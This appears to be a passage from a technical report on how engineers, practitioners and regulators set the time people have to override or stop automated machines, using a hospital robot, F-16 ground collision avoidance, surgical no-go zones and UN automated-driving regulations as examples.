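With either method, the question has to specify which time it means, because times vary between attempts. "How long does it take to reach the button?" could mean on average or on a bad night. A designer usually needs the time within which 95 of 100 attempts would succeed, and should ask for that.

### Five estimates for a ward robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to deliver medicines on a ward at 1.2 m/s. Five staff members estimate how long they would take to reach its stop button: 3, 4, 4, 6 and 10 seconds. The mean estimate is 5.4 seconds.

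| Figure used | Time | Distance the robot covers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 4 s | 4.8 m |
| Mean | 5.4 s | 6.5 m |
| Longest estimate | 10 s | 12 m |

As with the drivers' takeover times, a limit set at the mean would be too short for many people, and two of these five expect to need longer. In the time the average person takes to reach the button, the robot travels 6.5 metres, about the length of three hospital beds, and only then begins to brake.

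The longest estimate is worth asking about before anyone dismisses it as an outlier. The person who answered 10 seconds may be the only one who imagined helping a patient to walk and being unable to let go straight away. The others may have pictured themselves at the nurses' desk. If so, the five answers are for different situations, and their mean is not a valid estimate for any of them.

Even 10 seconds is not a safe upper limit. With the log-normal curve used earlier for drivers, these estimates give a 95th percentile of 10.7 seconds, but five guesses are too few to support that figure. Even if they were accurate measurements of five randomly chosen staff, there would be a 77 per cent chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five was among the slowest 5 per cent. The hospital would have to time 59 people to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that slowest group.

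If the robot can first detect a patient in its path at 4 metres and brakes at 1 m/s², the window for an override is 4/1.2 − 1.2/2, or 2.7 seconds. That is shorter than the quickest estimate, so the robot has to stop for people automatically.

The staff keep the decisions they have time to make. They can hold the robot outside a bay before a procedure starts, send it away when a patient is agitated, and decide whether it may carry on after an unexplained stop. They can also help choose its routes and hours. The stop button is still useful if the robot blocks a door or keeps nudging a bed, but the hospital cannot count on it to prevent a collision.

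### Trials with F-16 pilots

In a trial, practitioners can judge the timing of an intervention from experience instead of imagining it. Engineers repeat the same approach to a hazard, vary when the machine or the person acts, and ask the practitioners whether the action was too early, acceptable or too late. The US Air Force used a version of this method for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground.

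The Air Force had already tried warnings. The F-16 received six different warning systems, but its accident rate per flight hour did not change, according to Air Force Magazine. Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot. They also have to come early enough for a pilot to react, so they often come when the pilot has the situation under control. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learned to ignore such warnings or turn the systems off.

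Engineers gave the new system three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere. It must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Griffin and colleagues explain that a higher requirement overrides a lower one, so the system becomes inactive if preventing a collision might harm the aircraft or disrupt the mission. Preventing collisions ranks last because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off if it gets in their way, and then it protects nobody. With this order, the system by design will not prevent some crashes that a more intrusive one would have prevented.

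The developers ran flight tests in 1997, with Sweden as a partner, to find out when an intervention would interfere. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. Pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and then rated their anxiety at that moment. The rating showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended, which the timing alone could not show.

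Pilots in the trial were asked when they would no longer want to continue, which they know well. They were not asked how fast a disoriented pilot would react, because the automatic recovery does not depend on that. But the participants were alert and expected the ground, so the result is a limit on interference with a capable pilot and does not show how well an incapacitated one would cope.

### Where the 1.5 seconds came from

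Earlier developers tried to define a nuisance by height above the ground. The F-16 team used time, because the height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive depends on how steep the dive is. The table is for an aircraft flying at 200 m/s (720 km/h) over flat ground and pulling up at 5 g, five times the normal load. The figures leave out the time needed to roll upright and build up the load.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Time left before the pull-up must begin, from 300 m |
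|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4 m | 17 s |
| 30° | 134 m | 1.7 s |
| 60° | 480 m | None, already too late |

A system that always acted at 300 metres would infuriate the first pilot and fail to save the third.

Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accept an automatic recovery if it begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive pull-up would still miss the ground. Air Force Magazine gives the same 1.5 seconds as the time before impact. But in the 30-degree dive, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is at 150 metres and needs 134 metres to recover, so it has only 0.16 seconds left to start the pull-up.

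Accounts also differ on when the system acts. Koltai and colleagues say 1.5 seconds, while the Air Force's programme manager told the magazine that the team designed it to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. The programme manager's range better fits how the engineers used the 1.5 seconds, which was as a limit on the total allowance for errors in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted flight path. Each possible error makes the system act a little earlier to be safe, and these allowances must add up to no more than 1.5 seconds.

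### The recovery manoeuvre

Auto GCAS rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Fighter pilots learn a similar recovery in training. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that this familiarity increased the pilots' trust. Two arrow-shaped symbols on the pilot's display, which move toward each other as the recovery approaches, also increased it.

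The system can intervene late enough to avoid being a nuisance only if its manoeuvre is strong. In the 30-degree dive, a gentle 2 g pull-up would lose about 510 metres instead of 134 and would have to begin almost four seconds earlier, which pilots would find far too early. The late intervention they preferred therefore required a violent pull-up, which a limit chosen for comfort would have ruled out.

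A conscious pilot can still help. The first pilot the system saved pulled back on the stick as well and reached 7 g.

### Nuisance interventions and aircraft saved

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in 2014. One pilot told Fighter Sweep, an aviation website, that his squadron had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours. He also said there had been many complaints about strafing, in which pilots dive and fire at a ground target. By his account, pilots who flew the attack at the recommended speed and angle had no trouble, but those who were too slow and shallow, or too fast and steep, triggered a recovery. The rate in other squadrons could be quite different.

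JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the manufacturer credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air Combat Command describes one of these pilots, a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, so a faster warning could not have helped him. He was less than four seconds from death when the F-16 rolled upright and climbed.

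A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any flights on which the pilot had switched it off. It also doesn't show whether pilots take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively, or use the symbols on the display to judge how low they can go. Even so, the system rescues unconscious pilots and disturbs a squadron only about once in 300 hours, a much better result than six warning systems achieved.

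### Limits that belong to one group

Niedober and colleagues say the 1.5 seconds should apply to other fighters, because the point from which engineers measure it already depends on how tightly the aircraft can turn. But the figure does not apply to every kind of pilot.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a contractors' report for the FAA, examined a version for small civilian aircraft. They describe a scale that military test teams use for the time left before a recovery must begin:

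| Time left | How test teams treat it |
|---|---|
| More than 8 s | Routine, low risk |
| Less than 4 s | Medium risk |
| Less than 2.5 s | High risk |
| Less than 1.5 s | Only with a well-tested automatic recovery system |

These values assume attentive, highly trained crews flying a planned dive. For a disoriented civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for an automatic recovery to start 4 to 10 seconds before the last chance to recover. They base this on limited flight tests and acknowledge that nobody has statistically validated the risk levels in the military scale.

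The civilian recovery can also be gentler. Certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g, and the tests suggested that this may be enough if the system can choose between several escape routes, such as turning away from a mountain instead of climbing over it. Both the time limit and the envelope therefore depend on the practitioners and their work, and a system in a light aircraft that used the fighter pilots' 1.5 seconds would wait far too long before acting.

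### A skilled driver as the standard

Engineers can also derive limits from recordings of skilled people at work. They measure when each person starts to respond and how strongly, choose one percentile for the timing and one for the strength, and build a model that responds with those values. They can then run the model through thousands of situations too dangerous to stage.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, uses a model of this kind for cut-ins, where another vehicle moves into the car's lane just ahead. No car can avoid every cut-in collision, so the regulation requires the automated car to prevent those that, according to the model, a skilled and attentive driver could have prevented.

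The standard then depends on two numbers, the model driver's reaction delay t_d and braking a. If the other vehicle is slower by v_r, the model driver avoids it when the time to collision is longer than

t_d + v_r/2a

The following values are invented to show the effect of changing them. The other vehicle is 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower.

| Model driver | Delay | Braking | Shortest gap the driver can handle |
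|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 1.0 s | 5 m/s² | 20 m |
| Faster | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 11 m |

If an automated car hits a vehicle that cuts in 15 metres ahead, the car meets the standard based on the slower driver but fails the one based on the faster driver. A small change in either number therefore determines whether a manufacturer has to improve its sensors and brakes.

Governments and industry argued over these values, and the documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* include several rival papers from early 2020. On 21 January, the car makers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA responded to proposed deceleration thresholds. Two days later, Japan submitted its own performance thresholds for cut-ins. Germany explained the motivation for the cut-in requirements on 10 February, and OICA presented avoidance criteria on 12 February.

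A demanding standard protects more people in the car and in the vehicle ahead. It also pushes manufacturers towards harder braking, which endangers traffic behind, or larger following distances, which lead more vehicles to cut in. A lenient standard lets a machine crash in situations that a good driver would have survived.

The method has a weakness that choosing better numbers cannot remove. Recordings show what drivers did, but drivers may have responded to cues the car cannot detect, such as another driver glancing over their shoulder. A person who saw that glance and braked early appears in the data to have reacted very quickly. Drivers also had little say in how regulators used their skill. None of the 2020 papers with a named author is from an organisation that represents drivers.

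### Surgeons and no-go zones

Surgeons set limits more directly, because they can draw them for each patient. In a robot-assisted knee replacement, the surgeon uses a scan to plan how much bone to remove. With Stryker's Mako system, the surgeon then guides a saw attached to a robotic arm, and the arm resists when the blade reaches the edge of the planned cut. That edge defines the response envelope by place instead of force or speed.

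The surgeon knows which ligaments and blood vessels lie behind the bone and how close the blade has to come to them, while the engineers know how accurately the system can follow the boundary. Suppose the system may misplace the scan relative to the patient by 1 mm, the tracking cameras may be off by 0.5 mm, and the blade may bend by 0.5 mm. In the worst case, these errors add up and the blade is 2 mm beyond the line on the screen. If the surgeon has drawn that line 2 mm from a ligament to leave a safe gap, the blade could still reach the ligament.

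If the three errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 1.2 mm, which is a reasonable typical error but too small a margin around a structure that the blade must never touch. The surgeon and the engineers therefore have to agree how large an error to allow for around each structure.

If a zone is too large and covers bone that the surgeon needs to remove, the surgeon may have to switch off the boundary and finish without protection, much as pilots turned off their early warnings. Two surgeons can check a plan by drawing the zones separately and comparing them, since an area that only one of them protected may contain a risk the other overlooked.

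The approach suits bone because bone is rigid and the system can track it. Soft organs shift and change shape once an operation begins, so a zone drawn on an earlier scan may be in the wrong place. The surgeon also needs a quick way past the boundary, such as a switch to hold down, in case unexpected bleeding starts behind it.

### Objections and the freedom to make them

Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the air safety organisation ASASI. The developers responded with interviews, surveys and repeated design changes. Some objections were sound. Early nuisance warnings interfered with missions, and pilots who complained about strafing had identified a conflict between the system and a normal task. But the accident data contradicted the belief that only weak pilots hit the ground.

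Engineers should record each objection with its reason, test it where possible, and answer it in writing, because they cannot tell which kind of objection it is from the number of people who share it. In the ward example, the hospital could ask the person who estimated 10 seconds to act out the situation while someone times it.

Engineers should also be wary of guessing what practitioners want. Niedober and colleagues asked the Auto GCAS engineers which of ten levels of automation pilots would prefer. The engineers' most common guess was a system that does the whole job and then informs the pilot, but only 46 per cent of them chose it, compared with 65 per cent of pilots. These engineers had worked closely with pilots for years, so a team that has never met its users will probably do worse.

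People object openly only if it is safe to do so. A nurse who admits to needing 10 seconds may worry that her manager will consider her slow, and a driver who describes a near miss may expect a reprimand. Someone outside their management chain should therefore collect the estimates, remove the names and keep the estimates out of staff appraisals. Contractors and night staff need the same chance to take part, since they may work with the machine when the fewest colleagues are around to help.

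In the European Union, Directive 89/391 on safety at work requires employers to consult workers or their representatives when they plan and introduce new technology. It also protects workers who leave their post in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Consultation does not give workers a veto, so an employer can still keep a limit that workers consider unsafe.

The freedom to object also affects the response time. If staff have to justify every press of the stop button to a manager who is counting late deliveries, they will hesitate. A response time estimated in a calm workshop will then be too short for a busy ward, even though the robot and the distance to the button are the same.

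### Who signs

Asking practitioners to help set a limit should not make them liable for it. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. A nurse on the ward cannot stop the robot within 2.7 seconds and has no authority to lower its speed.

The signatures should follow the same division. The engineers sign for the calculations and for the errors they have allowed for. The practitioners sign only to confirm that their estimates and objections are recorded accurately, including those the designers rejected. A senior manager signs to accept the remaining risk and gives reasons for overruling any objection. This manager should have the power to slow the robot down, change its routes or withdraw it.

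An Air Force official would sign for the F-16's 1.5 seconds, not the test pilots whose comfort thresholds produced the figure. In a knee operation, the surgeon can reasonably sign for the position of the no-go zone, because they drew it and can change it. The manufacturer has to sign for the 2 mm by which the blade may cross it.

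## Writing the window and the envelope into a requirement

Before anyone approves a limit, engineers have to word it so that two readers would build and test the same thing. "An operator shall be able to stop the robot within five seconds" is too vague. The five seconds could begin when a person steps into the robot's path, when the sensors detect that person or when an alarm sounds. They could end when the operator presses the button or when the robot has stopped. The sentence also leaves out where the operator is, how hard the robot may brake and what it does if nobody presses anything.

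### The nine fields of a complete statement

| Field | What to write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Places, speeds, loads and weather for which the numbers hold | Someone applies a dry-floor stopping distance to a wet floor |
| Trigger | The event or reading that calls for an override | Testers disagree about whether an override was due |
| Start of the clock | An observable moment from which the time runs | The manufacturer counts from the hazard and the driver from the alarm |
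| Length of the window | The time until the response has to begin | The time includes seconds the machine needs for braking |
| Who acts | A person or an automatic function, and how ready they are | The number assumes an alert person with free hands |
| Allowed responses | Each response, with its limits | The override causes a different accident |
| Default | What the machine does if nobody acts | It carries on |
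| Resuming | When the machine may continue, and who decides | It repeats the mistake a second later |
| Evidence | The tests and measurements behind the numbers | Nobody can tell a measurement from a guess |

The wording of a requirement also affects how strict it is. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, defines three phrasings. A system must always meet a "shall" requirement, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" means that the system should generally succeed, although circumstances may prevent it. "Shall be designed to" is for behaviour that is hard to test directly, so the assessor examines the design instead. A machine that "shall aim to" respect a braking limit may therefore sometimes exceed it and still meet the requirement.

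### How UN Regulation No. 157 fills the fields

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, is one of the few legal texts with a number in most of the fields. The entries below come from the UN's amended text, in force since January 2023.

| Field | Regulation No. 157 |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between directions |
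| Trigger | A planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks, a failure, or an unavailable driver |
| Start of the clock | The start of the transition demand |
| Length of the window | At least 10 s before the fallback, except after a severe failure |
| Who acts | A driver in the seat, with the belt fastened, whom the car has judged to be available |
| Allowed responses | Fallback: braking with an aim of no more than 4 m/s². Emergency manoeuvre: up to full braking, or swerving |
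| Default | Stop in the place that reduces the risk most, with hazard lights on |
| Resuming | The driver moves the car off, and automated driving stays unavailable until the next engine start |
| Evidence | An audit of the safety design, track tests and road tests |

The ten seconds are the shortest time allowed between the start of the transition demand and the start of the fallback, which the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. Meanwhile, the car has to keep driving and dealing with whatever appears. It may slow down, but it should stop only if the situation requires it. Within four seconds, the warning has to become stronger and include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. Any film on the car's own screen has to stop as soon as the demand begins.

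For a planned event, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The next table assumes the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Braking distance | Latest point for the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m before the event |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m before the event |

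A map can easily provide half a kilometre of warning before an exit. Roadworks that the map does not show are harder to warn about. If the car detects them 300 metres ahead at 130 km/h, it has to start braking within 137 metres, or 3.8 seconds, to stop before them at a deceleration of 4 m/s². The driver still has ten seconds before the fallback, but only because the car brakes for the obstacle automatically. If a manufacturer specified the same ten seconds for a system without automatic braking, the driver would have less than four seconds to respond.

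The paragraph that sets the ten seconds gives no deadline for the fallback, so a car could apparently go on warning an unresponsive driver for much longer, provided it kept driving safely.

The field for who acts has its own time limits. The car must have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. A driver who loses consciousness may therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before the fallback has to be considered.

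### Three levels of braking

Regulation No. 157 uses deceleration to distinguish ordinary driving, the fallback and emergencies. A collision risk counts as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The car must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre, and any braking demand above 5 m/s² counts as one. The manoeuvre must continue until the risk has gone or the driver switches the system off.

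The 4 m/s² figure for the fallback is an aim. The car may exceed it for a very short time, for instance with a jolt to rouse the driver, or after a severe failure. A test reading of 4.3 m/s² therefore does not by itself prove a breach. An engineer who needs a strict limit can use the same number but needs different wording.

For vehicles that cut in, a formula replaces the words "in time". If v_r is the difference in speed, the car has to avoid the collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

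v_r/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time counts from the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The rule assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the time is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of just under 12 metres. This puts the legal standard close to the faster of the two invented model drivers in the earlier cut-in example. The requirement is also testable, because a tester can measure the gap and both speeds without deciding what a good driver would have done.

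### Overriding and switching off

The regulation distinguishes overriding the system from deactivating it. A driver overrides the steering by turning the wheel with more than a set force for more than a set time, and overrides the speed control by braking harder than the system is. Pressing the accelerator may also override the speed control. The system switches off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel, because otherwise braking could leave a car at motorway speed with nobody steering it. If someone brakes with no hands on the wheel, the car slows down, keeps steering and issues a transition demand.

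During a transition demand, the driver can also take over by holding the wheel if the car confirms that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they look mainly at the road, look at the mirrors or turn their head towards the driving task. Drivers in the test-track experiments who watched their car hit an obstacle would have met this criterion.

A requirement should state any exceptions next to the rule. According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed paragraphs allow two exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it would cause an imminent collision, and the car may delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre. There are good reasons for both exceptions, such as a sleeping driver who slumps against the wheel, but a driver who has read only the introduction would misunderstand who has priority.

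After an emergency stop, the car may drive off by itself once the risk has gone, but after a fallback it must not move until someone moves it manually. Under the regulation, then, a driver's failure to respond is a reason not to rely on the arrangement for the rest of the journey.

### Warnings under Regulation No. 171

Regulation No. 171 covers level 2 systems like BlueCruise and Autopilot. The driver remains responsible throughout, so there is no transition demand of the kind defined in No. 157. The system checks whether the driver has hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. If not, it gives increasingly insistent warnings, and if the driver still does not respond, it stops the car.

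The clock therefore starts when the driver becomes inattentive. If the system fails to recognise a stopped car while the driver is looking ahead, no warning is due and the clock does not start. The Official Journal of the European Union states in the same text that monitoring can detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged.

In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, criticises a newer set of UN rules for relying mainly on drivers staying "visually engaged". Its automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects to asking a driver to supervise a complex machine for long periods and then intervene "in a split second". The experiments with supervised cars support his objection. A requirement that specifies only where the driver looks fills in only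 half of the field for who acts.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, also mixes up the two regulations. It lists No. 157 among the rules for driver assistance, but the text of No. 157 puts the system "in primary control of the vehicle". An engineer who followed the overview might expect the driver to be watching the road during the ten seconds, but the driver may have been watching a film.

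### The automated-driving rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's vehicle regulation forum in Geneva voted for two sets of rules with the same technical content, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and draft UN Regulation No. 185. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task in their operating domain, including those in cars that may hand control back to a driver and those in driverless taxis.

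They work differently from No. 157. A report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes them as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, made up of claims, reasoning and evidence, that a system is safe enough. As Inside Global Tech explains, the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and an authority or assessor reviews the case.

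Requests to amend the rules refer to "the time available for transition" rather than to a number of seconds. Under this approach, the manufacturer therefore appears to be responsible for working out that time and defending it in the safety case, for each feature and operating domain. A car that crawls through traffic jams and one that travels at 130 km/h could have quite different times.

The edits in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) still include some numbers. An annex table lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² beside the entry for a fallback to a mitigated risk condition (the new name for a minimal risk condition). No. 157 limits the fallback to the same figure, but the annex threshold does not necessarily limit every fallback. The edits also set a recording interval for camera images, from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If a driver had ten seconds to take over and crashed at the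 end of them, the images would not show the start of the request, and investigators would have to get its time from other data.

The draft also set a default for what to do after a collision. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers and suppliers in the United States, it included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". Such a rule would have kept the Cruise robotaxi from dragging the pedestrian in San Francisco. The Alliance objects that in many places nobody with that authority arrives quickly, which is a fair criticism for a dark motorway but a weak argument against staying still in a city street.

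The Alliance also objects to the draft's requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". No driver, human or automated, can stop instantly or see past an obstruction. Regulation No. 157 instead requires the car not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This wording is less absolute but also less precise, and the cut-in formula shows how much work it takes to define "preventable" in a way a tester can measure.

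### The legal status of the new rules

The two texts belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent draft Regulation No. 185 to the members on 30 July 2026. They have six months to object, and it will be adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them do. The Korea Herald reports 62 members, so 13 objections would stop it. Everyone who voted in June was in favour, and the secretary of the responsible working party expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027. Until it does, it remains a draft and No. 157 is unaffected.

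GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have also joined. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for it and three that abstained: Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia. The GTR is already a global regulation, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of it into national law, and must notify the UN forum in writing if it decides it cannot.

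A guidance document is meant to explain how manufacturers and authorities should apply both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. The guidance creates no new obligations, so it cannot set a number of seconds where the texts give none, but it can influence what evidence an authority expects.

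### The changes requested in October 2026

In May 2026, before the vote, the group that drafted the rules put deactivation on GlobalAutoRegs' published list of items needing improvement. Deactivation is the procedure by which the system hands control to a person and switches off. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted change requests for the group's October meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. None of these requests has changed the rules so far.

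One request is to define when a system-initiated deactivation procedure begins, which the current text leaves unclear. Suppose that 60 seconds before the motorway ends, a car tells its driver to get ready, and with 15 seconds left it asks them to take over. If the first message starts the procedure, the manufacturer can claim a 60-second window, even though a driver who was reading had no reason to stop during the first 45 seconds. The requested change would make clear that an advance notice does not start the procedure, so manufacturers could give early notice without reducing the time the driver has to take over.

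The same countries and ETSC want the car's own films and games to stop when the procedure starts, as happens under No. 157. This fits well with the clarification, under which an early notice would not stop a film a minute too soon. The proposal would not affect handheld phones, whose use added more than a second to takeover times in the experiments.

Another request would require the system to end the procedure and carry out its fallback if the user is still not "suitably engaged" when time runs out. If the user had asked to take over and then failed to do so, the system could keep driving instead. In both cases, it would have to tell the user promptly that the procedure had ended, and why. This message matters because a person who believes they have control while the car is still driving itself may make a sudden input when they notice.

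If there is too little time for a transition, the car would have to go straight to its fallback. This requirement puts the basic condition for any override into legal language. It prevents a manufacturer from handing over a situation that nobody could handle in the remaining seconds and then blaming the driver.

The requests would also replace an abrupt handover with a gradual one. The system would have to keep the vehicle under safe control until the procedure is complete and reduce its own steering and braking as the user takes over. If the vehicle began to respond unsafely, the system could increase its control again. A car travelling at 100 km/h on a bend with a radius of 500 metres needs a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s² to follow the bend. If the system abruptly stops steering and the driver starts one second later, the car drifts almost 0.8 metres outwards, which is about as much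 room as a 1.9-metre-wide car has on each side in a 3.5-metre lane.

A drawback of gradual transfer is that two controllers share the wheel for a few seconds. If a driver swerves around an object that the sensors missed, the system may classify the swerve as unsafe driving and resist it. The pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem with a function that kept undoing their corrections. A complete requirement would therefore limit how strongly and how long the system may resist, and ensure that a firm input from the driver overrides the system. The summary of the request includes no such limits.

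The last major request would redefine "suitably engaged", the test for whether a person is ready to take over.

| | Current text | Requested text |
|---|---|---|
| Body | In contact with the steering wheel | In a physical position to operate the driving controls |
| Eyes | On the area relevant to driving | On any of several relevant areas, such as the road and the mirrors |
| Response | – | The user has responded appropriately to the transition |

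A hand on the wheel proves little, because a driver can touch the wheel with the seat tilted back and both feet away from the pedals, so the first change relaxes the requirement less than it seems to. The second change allows the glance in the mirror that many drivers in the BMW simulator left out. The third is the most valuable, because it requires something closer to understanding, but it is also the hardest to write down. A small steering correction could count as an appropriate response on a bend, but on a straight, empty road the right response may be to do nothing.

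The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. If the group adopts "appropriate response" without describing how to test it, it will add another requirement with no way to assess it.

### Fixed seconds or the manufacturer's own figure

A fixed time is easy to check because a tester can start a stopwatch at the transition demand and see whether the fallback begins before ten seconds have passed. Drivers also benefit from having the same minimum in every car, because they rent cars, borrow them and change brands. And a fixed minimum prevents a manufacturer from choosing a short time when its sensors' range is too short to allow a longer one.

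The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that US federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know whether they comply. It criticises the comparison with a competent and careful driver for lacking measurement criteria. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, agrees that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. Industry and consumer groups rarely agree on regulation, so the lack of such criteria is a weakness in the new rules.

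They disagree about the remedy. The Alliance wants regulators to define the safety objective and let manufacturers choose how to meet it, and it opposes detailed rules on their internal processes. The industry associations OICA and CLEPA praised the new rules for "maintaining flexibility for innovation", according to GlobalAutoRegs. Consumer Reports worries that a safety case without independent review will amount to a manufacturer's own assurance. It wants crash reports to state whether the system had requested human intervention or begun a fallback, and whether remote staff were involved, but it doesn't propose a number of seconds.

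Regulators have sound technical reasons for not fixing the time. Ten seconds would be enough for about 99 per cent of the drivers who had been reading in the earlier example, but perhaps for very few who had been asleep. In a traffic jam at 10 km/h, the car can simply stop, so the exact time hardly matters. A fixed number can also become a target. If the law requires ten seconds, a manufacturer whose own tests suggest that drivers need fifteen has little commercial reason to offer more than ten, and a court may be reluctant to call ten unsafe.

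The open approach, which lets manufacturers choose the number of seconds, is hard to justify without a rule on how many people they must test. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal on what counts as "sufficient" testing of the response to a fallback. The proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios, but it removes references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Tests on a dozen of the manufacturer's own employees would probably miss the slowest drivers.

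A regulator could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum time and the share of people who must be able to respond within the window. The manufacturer would then calculate how many seconds that share of its users needs in its own operating domain, and publish the figure. A car whose driver may sleep would get a much longer window than one whose driver may only read, but neither window could be shorter than the minimum. The requirement would remain measurable while allowing different values for different machines. It would also depend on a fallback that works when the remaining people do not respond.

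### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to disregard or override the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A postponement in July 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 largely doesn't cover cars, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

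The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an emergency stop to halt a dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. For autonomous mobile machines, it also provides for a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position, and alerts that person when they need to intervene.

Neither law specifies how many seconds the person must have. The phrases "a safe state" and "without creating additional risks" suggest a response envelope but don't set its limits. A manufacturer therefore has to fill in the same nine fields, taking the numbers from technical standards and its own measurements.

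### Two requirements for the ward robot

The requirement for the hospital's medicine robot needs at least two statements, because staff are too slow to respond to one kind of event but better placed than the robot to decide what to do in the other. The figures are invented, except those that follow from the robot's speed and braking.

| Field | A person steps out in front of the robot | The robot blocks an evacuation route |
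|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Level, dry ward corridors with any load up to the tested maximum; at most 1.2 m/s, and 0.5 m/s past doorways and corners | The same corridors, with the robot standing still |
| Trigger | Any part of a person is in the robot's path | The fire alarm sounds |
| Start of the clock | The person first becomes visible to the sensors | The first sound of the alarm |
| Length of the window | 0.48 s in an open corridor, 0.75 s at a doorway | 90 s |
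| Who acts | A monitor separate from the navigation software, which starts the brakes within 0.3 s | The nurse in charge or a named deputy, who may be busy with a patient |
| Allowed responses | Brake in a straight line at 1.0 to 1.5 m/s²; no swerving or reversing | Send the robot to the nearest marked bay at up to 0.5 m/s, or release its wheels and push it |
| Default | Stop and hold still if sensor data are missing or the monitor fails | Stay in place, flash a light and release the wheels so that anyone can push it |
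| Resuming | When the path has been clear for 3 s; after any contact, only when a member of staff has checked around and under it | When the nurse in charge declares the alarm over and restarts it |
| Evidence | Measured sensor delays and stopping distances with a full load | Timed fire drills, including at night |

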